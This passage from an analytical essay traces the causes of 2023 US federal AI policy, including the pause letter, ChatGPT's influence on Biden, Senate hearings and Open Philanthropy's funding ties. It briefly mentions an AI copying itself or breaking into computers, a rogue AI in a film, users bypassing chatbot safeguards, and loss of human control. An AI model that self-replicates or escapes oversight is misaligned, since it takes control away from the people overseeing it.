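The safety chapter of the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) lists among the long-term risks "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence," perhaps through self-modifying AI. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can match people at a wide variety of tasks. The plan adds that such risks are hard to quantify and need more research.

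But the extinction statement cannot have prompted the passage, because the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Takes New Steps to Advance Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023) announced the plan on 23 May, a week before the center published its statement. The pause letter came two months before the announcement, so an official could have added the passage because of it, but the way the government put the plan together makes this less likely. According to NITRD (2023), the federal program that coordinates computing research, the plan combined text from the 2016 and 2019 versions with updates based on a federal agency review and replies to a public request for comments.

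Some of those replies came from people who worried about advanced AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, sent its comments in March 2022, a year before the pause letter. GCRI (2022) quoted the 2016 plan's description of building human values into AI as an open research problem, and agreed that it was important. *Recommendations to OSTP*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and technology, advised caution about long-term research that could lead to "general purpose" or "human-like" AI.

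The 2016 version of NITRD's *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* already quoted "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence," which Tegmark and Stuart Russell wrote with a colleague. So officials drafting federal research plans were reading safety advocates more than six years before the pause letter. This is better evidence of the advocates' influence than the newsletter's argument, but it suggests that their influence came through academic papers and public comments, well before the publicity of 2023.

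The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces that year's official assessment, which said long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy" but favored research on the longer-term problems. The 2023 plan describes the danger more bluntly, but it too recommends only research, and does so in a short passage. It covers bias, privacy, testing and security at much greater length.

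### The meeting with Bruce Reed

The best evidence that advocates influenced a decision-maker comes from a private meeting. Bruce Reed, a deputy White House chief of staff, led the work on the October executive order. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile Politico published after Biden signed the order, Reed hosted three experts from the Center for Humane Technology that spring, including Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist and well-known critic of social media.

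The visitors told Reed that generative AI would soon be able to instantly find and exploit security flaws in computer code, and to copy a person's voice from three seconds of speech. Harris said society had already fought one battle with AI, over social media, and lost. Reed said the meeting strengthened his belief that generative AI could shake the foundations of American life.

The official in charge of the order named a particular meeting and said it had affected him, and such evidence is rare. KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that Harris also met the president in San Francisco in June.

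But Reed needed little convincing. He had helped set up the Center for Humane Technology in 2018, so he already agreed with the people he was hearing from. In early 2021 he gave a new colleague a list of technology problems to work on, with AI as the last item, and he later oversaw the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. By the time of the meeting, Biden and his chief of staff had put him in charge of AI strategy. Harris probably did "harden" Reed's views rather than change them. Without the meeting, Reed would almost certainly still have worked on an order, perhaps with less urgency.

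The fears Reed later described were also quite different from the extinction statement. He wanted to protect people's ability to tell what is real, and said that voice cloning kept him up at night. The White House did worry about homemade biological weapons, he said, but "we're just as worried about what scammers can do." He described the president's concerns similarly, telling Fortune (2023) that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" and mentioning fake images of Biden and his dog. Biden questioned both executives and civil society advocates at several gatherings, so both groups had a hearing. On the day he met Harris, Biden recalled meetings with his science advisers and with the chief executives (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities and Managing the Risks*, 2023).

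How much this helps the case depends on whether Harris's group counts as an independent safety advocate. It fits the definition in that it worked outside the companies and pressed for action on serious dangers. But it came to AI from social media rather than from decades-old arguments about superintelligence, and its success with Reed is little evidence of whether the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety also succeeded.

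### The 25 July hearing

Two of the three witnesses at the Senate subcommittee's second hearing on AI, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were independent scientists. The third, Dario Amodei, was a company executive. All three had signed the extinction statement.

Bengio and Russell, two of the most respected people in the field, presented the advocates' concerns to senators. Bengio asked for licenses for developers, independent audits and a large increase in safety research. Russell wanted a kill switch that would operate if an AI system copied itself or broke into other computers, and he wanted the government to be able to take rule-breaking systems off the market.

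The hearing took place four days after the White House announced the voluntary commitments, when officials were already developing the executive order, so it cannot have prompted either one. It could have affected their details, or the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September. But the advocates' contribution is difficult to separate from that of Amodei, the chief executive of an AI company. He warned that within two or three years AI could allow many more people to carry out biological attacks, and biological weapons later featured prominently in the order. A senator who left the hearing worried about these weapons may well have been responding to his testimony.

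The pause letter may have helped Bengio and Russell get invited to testify, but they were strong candidates anyway, since Bengio had a Turing Award and Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook. Blumenthal listened to both of them but dismissed the idea of a pause at the same hearing.

### What the advocates did not get

No company paused, and a year after the letter Aguirre wrote that the firms had, if anything, sped up. In September 2023 Tegmark told Albergotti that the United States had no AI regulation at all and was "totally the Wild West." In the institute's six-month review, Gary Marcus complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and pointed out that no new laws had passed. Aguirre told Axios that the voluntary commitments, the White House's main achievement up to then, were "not nearly up to the task."

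The advocates' unhappiness with federal policy suggests that they didn't control it, but they could still have had a large effect on it. If the pause letter led senators to take up AI in the spring instead of the autumn, or persuaded a few officials to think about loss of control as well as fraud, it had a real effect even though training never stopped. Bengio was more positive than Marcus in the same review. He thought that governments and lawmakers had "shown great openness to dialogue."

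The executive order came about five weeks after those complaints. In September the institute had recommended that the government require owners of very large amounts of computing power to register it, and the order required companies to report large computing clusters and large training runs. The institute had also wanted companies to need a license before releasing powerful systems, but the order did not include this. The overlap on computing power suggests the institute may have influenced the order, but RAND, a policy research organization with close links to government, was another possible source because it was promoting its own plan for controlling powerful models.

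## The case that ChatGPT and the government's own plans drove it

Federal officials were writing AI policy well before the pause letter or Altman's testimony. A third explanation of what happened in 2023 is that ChatGPT made AI impossible for officials to ignore, and the White House already had documents and people ready to respond. On this view, neither company executives nor safety advocates deserve much credit for what followed. Biden would have taken up AI that spring, and probably signed some kind of order, even if Altman had never gone to Washington and nobody had written an open letter.

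### What the government had already done

The White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 73-page document set out five principles: automated systems should be safe and effective, they should not discriminate, they should respect privacy, people should know when one is in use, and people should be able to turn to a human instead. An Associated Press report in Fortune noted that the document had no specific means of enforcement.

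NIST released its risk management framework on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT, but the chatbot did not prompt it. CSET's timeline of federal policy, *Summer of AI Action*, shows that the center had already sent NIST comments on the framework in September 2022. On 30 March 2023, the president's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, announced a new resource center based on the framework. *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023) reported that she also wanted the government to provide shared computing power and data for AI researchers. The pause letter had made news only the day before, so it can hardly have prompted either plan.

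Bruce Reed, who later led the work on the executive order, had worked for the Center for Humane Technology and had distrusted large technology firms for years before ChatGPT, mainly because of social media. He also knew the president well. In the House Oversight Committee's *Interview of Bruce Reed* (2025), he said that he became Biden's chief of staff in 2011, when Biden was vice president, and that he sat next to him in the campaign van before the 2020 election. By the time of the interview, Reed was head of AI at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children's online safety.

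But the government's plans were moving slowly. *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a June 2023 CNN report by Diamond, draws on interviews with several people who had advised the White House on AI. They thought the Blueprint was an important foundation, but had worried that the administration was not giving AI enough attention. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, said that "my responses would be very different" if the interview had taken place six months earlier. So the existing plans alone cannot explain the events of 2023; at most, they explain what officials drew on once something else had made them hurry.

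### The demonstration in the Oval Office

Most insiders say ChatGPT drove the federal action. In the spring of 2023, Prabhakar took a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden how it worked. Biden had recently given Bruce Springsteen the National Medal of Arts and joked about a Supreme Court case between Springsteen's home state, New Jersey, and Biden's own, Delaware. Prabhakar and her colleagues had ChatGPT explain the case to a first grader, write a legal brief about it, and turn it into a Springsteen song. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog Commander sitting behind the president's desk.

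Prabhakar described the meeting in an interview with Steven Levy of WIRED, which the newsletter Ben's Bites reproduced. She recalled Biden saying, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that," and said that mainly his sense of urgency changed in that period. In TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), she said that he immediately asked how people would use the technology and what other countries were doing about it.

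Levy's article puts the demonstration in March, while Diamond and NBC News' *Biden quietly tapped Obama to help shape his AI strategy* put it in April. April is more likely, because Springsteen received his medal on 21 March and both Diamond and NBC News place the demonstration weeks after the ceremony. The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March. Even if Levy is right, the demonstration came at most one day before the letter, so it is poor evidence that Biden's interest came first.

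Diamond offers better evidence for that. He reported that by the time of the demonstration it had been clear inside the West Wing "for weeks" that AI should be a top priority. If the demonstration took place in early April, those weeks began in mid-March or earlier, before the letter reached the newspapers.

On 4 April Biden discussed AI with his council of science and technology advisers. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (2023), he cited the Blueprint, said companies should make sure their products are safe before release, and warned that social media had already shown what powerful technology can do without safeguards. He did not mention the pause letter. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he said, "It remains to be seen. It could be." The letter had been in the news for six days, so it could have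 affected what he said. It probably did not cause the meeting, since arranging for a council of outside scientists to meet at the White House usually takes longer than that.

### What aides say moved Biden

According to his aides, Biden worried most about faked images and cloned voices. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that this worry led him to make labeling AI-generated material a priority. He also wanted to protect older people from callers who use a cloned voice to pose as a relative. *Biden's legacy on AI policy* (Shivaram, 2024) replayed a speech in which Biden said he had watched a fake video of himself and wondered, "when the hell did I say that?"

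The other motive was regret about social media. Biden thought the government had been late to deal with its risks and that young people's mental health had suffered as a result. He said so to his science advisers in April and again in San Francisco on 20 June, according to a collection of press coverage at the American Presidency Project. Blumenthal gave the same reason for his Senate hearing in May. The two men reached this view separately, and both had watched the fight over social media for years, so neither needed an AI executive or a safety advocate to suggest it.

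Reed also mentioned that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, the film would have given him plenty to worry about. The film opened in July 2023, when officials were already working on an executive order, so it cannot have started that work. But nothing else in these accounts connects Biden's own fears to an AI beyond human control.

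Jeff Zients, who became White House chief of staff in February 2023, seems to have responded to the president's concern by scheduling regular work on AI. Diamond reported that Zients's office had been holding meetings on AI two or three times a week since earlier that spring, and that senior advisers regularly discussed it at their Saturday strategy sessions. Zients told him that on AI, "You've got to measure time in weeks." One official called Zients an "accelerator" of the work. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office while it developed the Blueprint, told Shivaram that the administration came under pressure after ChatGPT and moved fast.

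Some of that pressure came from abroad. Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT over privacy around the time of the demonstration, and the European Union was already negotiating a broad AI law. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), held for the 4 May meeting with the chief executives, the first reporter to ask a question pointed out that the EU had acted much more swiftly. Boak and O'Brien also reported significant pressure from labor and civil rights groups, which wanted the order to address harms AI was already causing.

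The White House also seems to have wanted more than the companies offered. On the day of the voluntary commitments, Zients told Axios (2023) that Biden would ask Congress for more authority and resources to regulate AI. In Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming ‘fast’* (2023), Prabhakar said that market competition limits how far any company can go, however good its intentions.

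### The dates side by side

Many of the possible causes fall within a few months of each other, and putting them in order rules some of them out.

| Date | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2022 | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | White House |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| January 2023 | Altman starts meeting members of Congress | OpenAI |
| 26 January 2023 | AI Risk Management Framework | NIST |
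| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter, in the news from 29 March | Advocates |
| Late March or early April 2023 | ChatGPT demonstration for Biden | White House |
| 4 April 2023 | Biden meets his science advisers | White House |
| 4 May 2023 | Harris and Biden meet four chief executives | White House and companies |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies | Senate and OpenAI |
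| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | Advocates, with company signatories |
| 20 June 2023 | Biden meets academics and advocates | White House and outside critics |
| 21 July 2023 | Voluntary commitments | White House and companies |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive order | White House |

The Blueprint came before everything else in the table, including ChatGPT, so nothing either group did in 2023 can have caused it. Altman's testimony and the extinction statement came after both the April meeting and the May meeting with the chief executives, so they cannot have prompted either meeting. The pause letter and Altman's private conversations in Washington could have contributed to the May meeting.

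On 20 June, officials told Diamond to expect commitments from companies by the following month and said they were laying the groundwork for executive orders. The White House fact sheet of 21 July shows that an order was in preparation by then, but Diamond's report dates the work to at least a month earlier. Biden's meeting in San Francisco took place on the day of the report, too late to have started the work on either the commitments or an order.

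Altman testified five weeks before Diamond's report, and the extinction statement came out three weeks before it. Either could have persuaded officials to do more, but neither could have started the meetings, which began earlier in the spring. The dates don't rule out the pause letter, which came out at about the time officials began meeting so often.

ChatGPT passes all of these timing tests after November 2022 simply because it came first, which is a weakness of the method. The same is true of Altman's first visits to Congress in January, though he was talking to lawmakers then, while the commitments and the order came from the White House.

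### Why GPT-4 and the pause letter are hard to separate

OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the date on the pause letter. If officials' interest in AI jumped between early March and mid-April, as Diamond's account suggests, either event could explain it. Officials usually take several weeks to react to news, because someone has to ask for a briefing, find a date and invite people. A White House meeting in mid-April could therefore be a late response to GPT-4 or a quick response to the letter.

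To separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of the letter, a researcher would want a period when GPT-4 was out and the letter was not. That period lasted eight days, or about two weeks if it runs until the press noticed the letter. Google gives weekly search figures for periods as long as a year, so the gap contains only one or two data points. Other things also happened in those two weeks, such as Google beginning to let the public try its own chatbot, Bard, on 21 March.

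The letter was also partly a response to GPT-4, which set the limit above which its signers wanted training to stop. If the model had disappointed people, the institute might have attracted fewer signatures or waited for a better moment. Some of the attention the letter drew should therefore be credited to GPT-4, which would have been just as impressive without the letter. The letter's counterfactual effect is whatever it added to the interest GPT-4 would have caused anyway, and nobody has measured that.

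### How much attention rose, and when

Congress was interested in AI before ChatGPT. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the Congress that sat from January 2019 to January 2021 mentioned AI in legislation and reports more than three times as often as the one before it, and considered 173 pieces of legislation that dealt with or mentioned AI. Pirate Wires, a technology news site, argues that the first Trump administration began national AI policy and that Biden's gets the credit because ChatGPT was released while he was in office.

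Those 173 pieces of legislation average about 87 a year, and Stanford HAI counted 88 bills in 2022. The two counts may use different definitions, but they suggest that the number was about the same shortly before ChatGPT as it had been a few years earlier. It then doubled to 181 in 2023. A slow rise already under way would not produce that pattern, so something new must have happened at the end of 2022 or during 2023. The release of ChatGPT fits that timing, but annual totals cannot show whether the increase began in January or only after the pause letter.

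A former congressional staffer's account in Tech Policy Press suggests that lawmakers were paying attention to AI before the pause letter. In February, more than a month before the letter, Kevin Roose of The New York Times described a disturbing conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which ran on OpenAI's technology. The staffer had seen technology journalism get lawmakers' attention before, "but this was different." This is only one person's memory, but the staffer knew how Congress normally reacted to such stories.

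Legislators in other countries also paid more attention to AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) found that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world rose 74 percent, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, with mentions in 49 countries. Dinners at the Capitol cannot have caused most of that increase, but ChatGPT could have, because people in much of the world were using it. Foreign legislators could also read open letters, though.

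Congress talked more about AI in 2023 but did not pass more AI laws. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2023) reported that 10 percent of federal AI bills passed in 2022, which would be about nine of the 88. Only one passed in 2023.

In December 2023, a researcher in AI governance used Google search data to study whether talk of extinction had drawn attention away from the harms AI was already causing. The researcher, who acknowledged being closer to the people worried about extinction, compared searches for existential risk from AI with searches for 14 other topics, including copyright, algorithmic bias, and people and organizations known for work on present harms.

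The analysis used data from the start of 2022 and a simple causal model. Interest in AI generally affects both interest in existential risk and interest in each of the other topics. Interest in existential risk may then have an effect of its own on those topics. If the relationships are linear, the model for each topic is

*Y* = *a* + *bX* + *cA* + *e*

where *Y* is interest in the topic, *X* is interest in existential risk, *A* is interest in AI generally, and *e* is everything else. The number *b* is the effect of interest in existential risk once general interest in AI is held constant, measured in standard deviations.

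For ten of the 14 topics, the 95 percent interval for *b* included zero. Of the other four estimates, two were positive and two negative. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and an equal fall in searches for copyright. Yet copyright searches were 1.3 standard deviations higher after the spring's publicity than between ChatGPT's release and that publicity. Over the same period, searches for existential risk fell from their peak.

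These estimates are causal only if nothing outside the model moves *X* and *Y* together. A television program about AI might lead viewers to look up both extinction and algorithmic bias, and this would wrongly appear in the model as an effect of one on the other. The researcher accepted that the model was inaccurate, that it probably left out such common causes, and that the results were weak evidence. The searches also came from the public, and officials may have had different interests.

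Even so, the pattern is roughly what the third explanation predicts. Interest in AI spread to subjects that neither company executives nor safety advocates were pushing, and it lasted after the alarm about extinction had died down. The researcher found the same breadth in Congress, where members introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights in July and on deepfakes and election interference in September. But part of the explanation is built into the model, which treats the surge of interest in AI as a cause of interest in existential risk and does not test whether some of the influence ran the other way.

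### How far to trust the insiders

Much of the evidence about Biden's motives comes from people who worked for him, several of whom spoke to reporters around the time he signed the order. In their flattering account, the president tried a new technology, immediately saw its dangers and told his staff to hurry. A chief of staff would be unlikely to tell a reporter that a company's lobbying had set the president's priorities, even if it had. TIME suggested that the order might not have happened without Prabhakar, which seems to give too much credit to a demonstration of a publicly available chatbot.

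But some people with less reason to flatter the White House also pointed to ChatGPT. The advisers who told Diamond that it had changed things also complained about how little the administration had done before. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had left the White House science office the previous summer, told him that ChatGPT had "democratize[d] the fear" of AI, and that both Congress and the White House then became much more active. Hawley, a Republican with no wish to help Biden, gave a similar explanation for the May hearing. Since these people agree with the president's aides about ChatGPT, it is reasonable to believe them on that point.

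It is harder to believe that the government's own deliberations excluded the two groups. The council that Biden consulted on 4 April included executives from Microsoft and Google. Boak (2023) reported that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, hosted a fundraiser for Biden on 19 June, the day before the president met critics of the industry. Reed said a meeting with Tristan Harris had strengthened his views. ChatGPT may have made officials want advice on AI, but the people they consulted included executives and advocates.

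### A company's product as a cause

OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT, and Microsoft chose to put a chatbot in its search engine. If those products got Washington's attention, companies building frontier AI caused a good deal of the federal action, though by selling to the public rather than by lobbying. Nothing suggests that OpenAI released ChatGPT to influence federal policy, and no company executive is present in any account of the Oval Office demonstration.

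Politicians would have seen what ChatGPT could do even if Altman had released it and then refused to talk to them. Without the release, he would have had much less to show the 60 House members who came to dinner in May. Another company would probably have released something similar before long, so OpenAI's decision may mainly have made federal action happen sooner.

### What ChatGPT does not explain

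Seeing ChatGPT write Springsteen songs can make a president pay attention to AI, but it gives him no particular reason to worry about biological weapons or loss of human control. The Blueprint doesn't either, since it mostly concerns people whom automated systems treat unfairly, for instance when they apply for jobs, loans or medical care. The NIST framework does advise developers to stop when a system presents catastrophic risks, but only in passing. Concern about deepfakes and regret over social media explain the order's provisions on labeling and fraud much better than they explain its reporting rule for very large models.

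Officials could have identified some of the more serious dangers without help from advocates. When the Associated Press asked Prabhakar in August which uses of AI concerned her, her first example was a user who bypasses a chatbot's safeguards and gets it to explain how to build a weapon. That risk might have occurred to anyone who had spent an afternoon trying to trick ChatGPT. By June, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also had staff working on the cybersecurity risks of AI, and national security staff consider weapons as part of their job.

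Concern about loss of control is harder to explain this way, because the chatbots of early 2023 showed no obvious sign of escaping human control. The idea that a future model might do so came from researchers who had discussed it for years, some at universities and nonprofits and others at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

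## The case that executives and advocates were one coalition

Before 2023, a fairly small group of people worried about losing control of advanced AI. Some worked at nonprofits and universities, others at the companies building frontier AI, and a few had shared a house. In October 2023 Politico published an investigation into the money and friendships that connected them. If the advocates and the executives belonged to one network, it may be a mistake to count them as two causes of federal action and ask which mattered more.

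### The money and the family ties

Lazzaro (2023) summarized Politico's findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The network centered on Open Philanthropy, which gave away money mainly on behalf of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported that the network was pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks, and that critics feared this would distract Congress from rules that would restrict companies sooner. Lazzaro went further, describing the operation as Silicon Valley trying to sway officials "quietly from the inside."

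The largest tie to a company began in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic.

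Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, he and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. The stake may have been worth much less in 2023, but it gave the main donor behind many safety groups a financial interest in a frontier AI company.

On the advocates' side, Politico pointed to a $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* gives the sum as $5,160,000 and the date as November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists another $4,025,729 in April 2023, the month before the statement. So the center had received about $9.2 million from one funder by the time it published the statement. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety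 — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes a third grant, for $1,866,559, as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations, which suggests that the funder was winding down its support.

Some of the same money went to the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that Open Philanthropy had partly funded the institute and had spent more than $330 million in total on preventing harm from future AI models.

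### How Open Philanthropy explained the OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy had published its reasons for the OpenAI grant, and disclosed the personal ties, six years before Politico's report. It said OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed the larger partnership in reply. It thought that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and would have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It expected to benefit more from having a say in how OpenAI handled safety and governance than from the research the grant funded.

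Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and on future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with groups that studied AI risk, and to help shape policy discussions if transformative AI seemed close. It planned to judge the partnership partly by whether OpenAI acted differently as a result.

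According to Open Philanthropy's explanation, the grant was meant to give people worried about AI some influence over OpenAI. Critics suspect that it instead made those people gentler with the company. A board seat and a shared house could have had either effect. OpenAI's staff reviewed the explanation before Open Philanthropy published it, so it is not a neutral assessment. But it is hard to call the grant covert, because Open Philanthropy disclosed on the same page that its own executive was engaged to be married.

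The funder now calls itself Coefficient Giving. In 2026 its chief executive said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves," according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The same article called the organization a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expected it to handle a large share of new AI fortunes. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* examined how much Anthropic's staff might soon give to charity. Safety groups may therefore depend on AI fortunes much more than they did in 2023, when most of this funding came from Facebook.

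### Bootleggers and Baptists

Two groups can push for the same rule without sharing a funder or even liking each other. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. As a government economist in the 1970s, he had expected industries to oppose costly regulations and was surprised that some feared losing the ones they had.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. Politicians can pass a law that pleases both groups, and voters mostly hear from the Baptists.

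The bootleggers care a great deal about how lawmakers write the rule, because a ban on drinking on Sundays might suit the Baptists just as well but would take away the bootleggers' customers. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) gives a real case from the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers to clean their exhaust even if they burned cleaner coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States did too, because the law removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal.

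In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used the bootleggers-and-Baptists model against supporters of AI regulation in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and from open-source software, which anyone can copy and modify. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and gave the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which he said the big banks had co-opted.

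Andreessen had interests of his own. As an investor in start-ups, he had reason to dislike rules that they would struggle to meet. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*, reported that he also sat on the board of Meta and that his firm would not give examples of the "big companies" he was accusing. These interests don't make him wrong about OpenAI, but his argument deserves the same suspicion he applied to everyone else.

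He also stretched the model by claiming that universities, think tanks and activist groups paid some Baptists to spread alarm, which made them bootleggers. But Yandle's bootleggers profit from the rule itself. A safety researcher's salary may depend on donors staying worried, but it would not rise because Congress made OpenAI get a license. Moskovitz fits the definition better, since a law that kept out new competitors could have raised the value of his stake in Anthropic. That is a reason to look closely at his grants, though it does not show why he made them.

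Yandle himself applied the theory to Altman in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in Reason in 2024. He thought Altman's warnings filled the Baptists' role, and that a license could give OpenAI a head start because the company would help write the standards for everyone else. He left open whether Altman was sincere ("who can know?").

The independent advocates may have added little if one executive can supply both the moral argument and the business support. But Yandle's original theory suggests that both groups were necessary. In 1999 he argued that neither moral appeals nor campaign money can produce lasting regulation alone: "It takes both." If he was right, removing either group would have prevented the rule, so both would count as causes. Calling them one coalition would hide the theory's most useful point, that the two groups contribute different things.

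The executive order of October 2023 fits neither version well. Yandle suggested looking for rules that are stricter for newcomers than for existing firms. The order's reporting duty instead applied above a level of computing power that probably only the richest developers could reach. Trump also revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it, whereas the theory predicts that a rule backed by both moral campaigners and powerful companies will last.

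### Shared funders, shared beliefs and joint action

People who describe the executives and advocates as one coalition may mean that the two groups shared funders, held the same beliefs or acted together. Critics often treat evidence of shared funding as if it proved that the groups acted together.

There is good evidence that OpenAI, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute all received money from Open Philanthropy, but the money mattered much more to some of them than to others. OpenAI's $30 million grant covered three years and ended well before ChatGPT's release. By October 2023, according to Lazzaro's newsletter, OpenAI's revenue was running at $1.3 billion a year, or more than the whole grant every nine days. A threat from Open Philanthropy to stop funding OpenAI in 2023 would therefore have had no effect. Losing $9.2 million would probably have mattered to the Center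 for AI Safety.

How a donor made their fortune also doesn't reliably predict what the people they fund will argue for. Moskovitz made his at Facebook, now Meta, whose chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous" in an interview Matsakis mentioned.

The evidence of shared beliefs is even stronger. In 2017, Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with it and concerned about the risks of advanced AI. The two organizations had disagreed at first because OpenAI wanted to distribute AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secure. By the time of the grant, Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, although it expected some in the future. In 2023, executives from three frontier companies signed the extinction statement.

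OpenAI's leaders held these beliefs before the grant. Altman had published his fears about superhuman AI in 2015, two years before Karnofsky joined the board, and Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI partly because of its leaders' views. So the executives would probably have warned Congress about extreme risks without the grant. But if the executives and advocates had drawn on the same arguments for years, nobody can tell from an official's new fear of runaway AI which group caused it.

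Joint action is the hardest of the three to show. The extinction statement is the clearest case, but it asked for no particular policy. Microsoft and OpenAI coordinated their messages, but both are companies. Matsakis reported, citing an unnamed source, that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had been coordinating with the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Both had received money that came from Open Philanthropy, and neither responded to a request for comment. But neither is an AI company, and the institute only began publishing research in September 2023, two months after the voluntary commitments.

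Lazzaro also relayed Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, including one in Blumenthal's office who had come straight from OpenAI.

Some of the newer groups had no known money from Open Philanthropy. The founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Matsakis he was funding it himself, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute relied on anonymous donors from technology and finance. Both founders had once been active in effective altruism, a charitable movement that had made preventing an AI catastrophe one of its main aims. Matsakis reasonably saw them as part of one intellectual tradition, but people who share a tradition can reach similar conclusions without anyone organizing them.

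If executives and advocates formed a coalition in the strong sense, meaning they agreed on what to ask Washington for, there should be a draft, a message or a participant's recollection of the agreement. Nobody has produced one. They could have agreed privately and left no record, so this does not rule out a coalition, but the only public evidence of one is a one-sentence statement about extinction that members of both groups signed.

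### The disagreement over a pause

The pause letter suggests that executives and advocates were not working from a common plan at the start. It asked the leading companies to stop training the models their businesses would depend on. The companies kept training, and Altman told senators that he disagreed with the letter.

The two sides also disparaged each other's achievements. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thought little of the July commitments. Reid Hoffman, whose company Inflection was one of the seven that made them, accused the pause letter's organizers of claiming that only they truly cared about humanity, and told Axios that the letter "hurts the cause."

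Hoffman's wording gives the coalition view some support, because he seems to have thought that he and the organizers shared a cause and disagreed about tactics. But they disagreed about whether to stop building more powerful models, the question on which the companies had most to lose, and the executives would not agree to stop. By September Aguirre had softened his goal to "slowing down" AI, and he hoped that a British summit that autumn, with China in a leading role, would help. He also hoped for American legislation in 2024, so he still wanted much more than promises.

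Elon Musk may also have been a bootlegger, someone who supports a restriction because he would profit from it. He signed the pause letter in March and announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. A six-month halt at the level of GPT-4 would have given a newcomer time to catch up. This is a reason to doubt Musk's motives, but it also makes a coalition between the letter's supporters and OpenAI less likely, because he would have been competing with OpenAI.

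The companies also disagreed among themselves, so the advocates had no single industry position to join. IBM opposed a new agency, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed the licensing that Altman had suggested.

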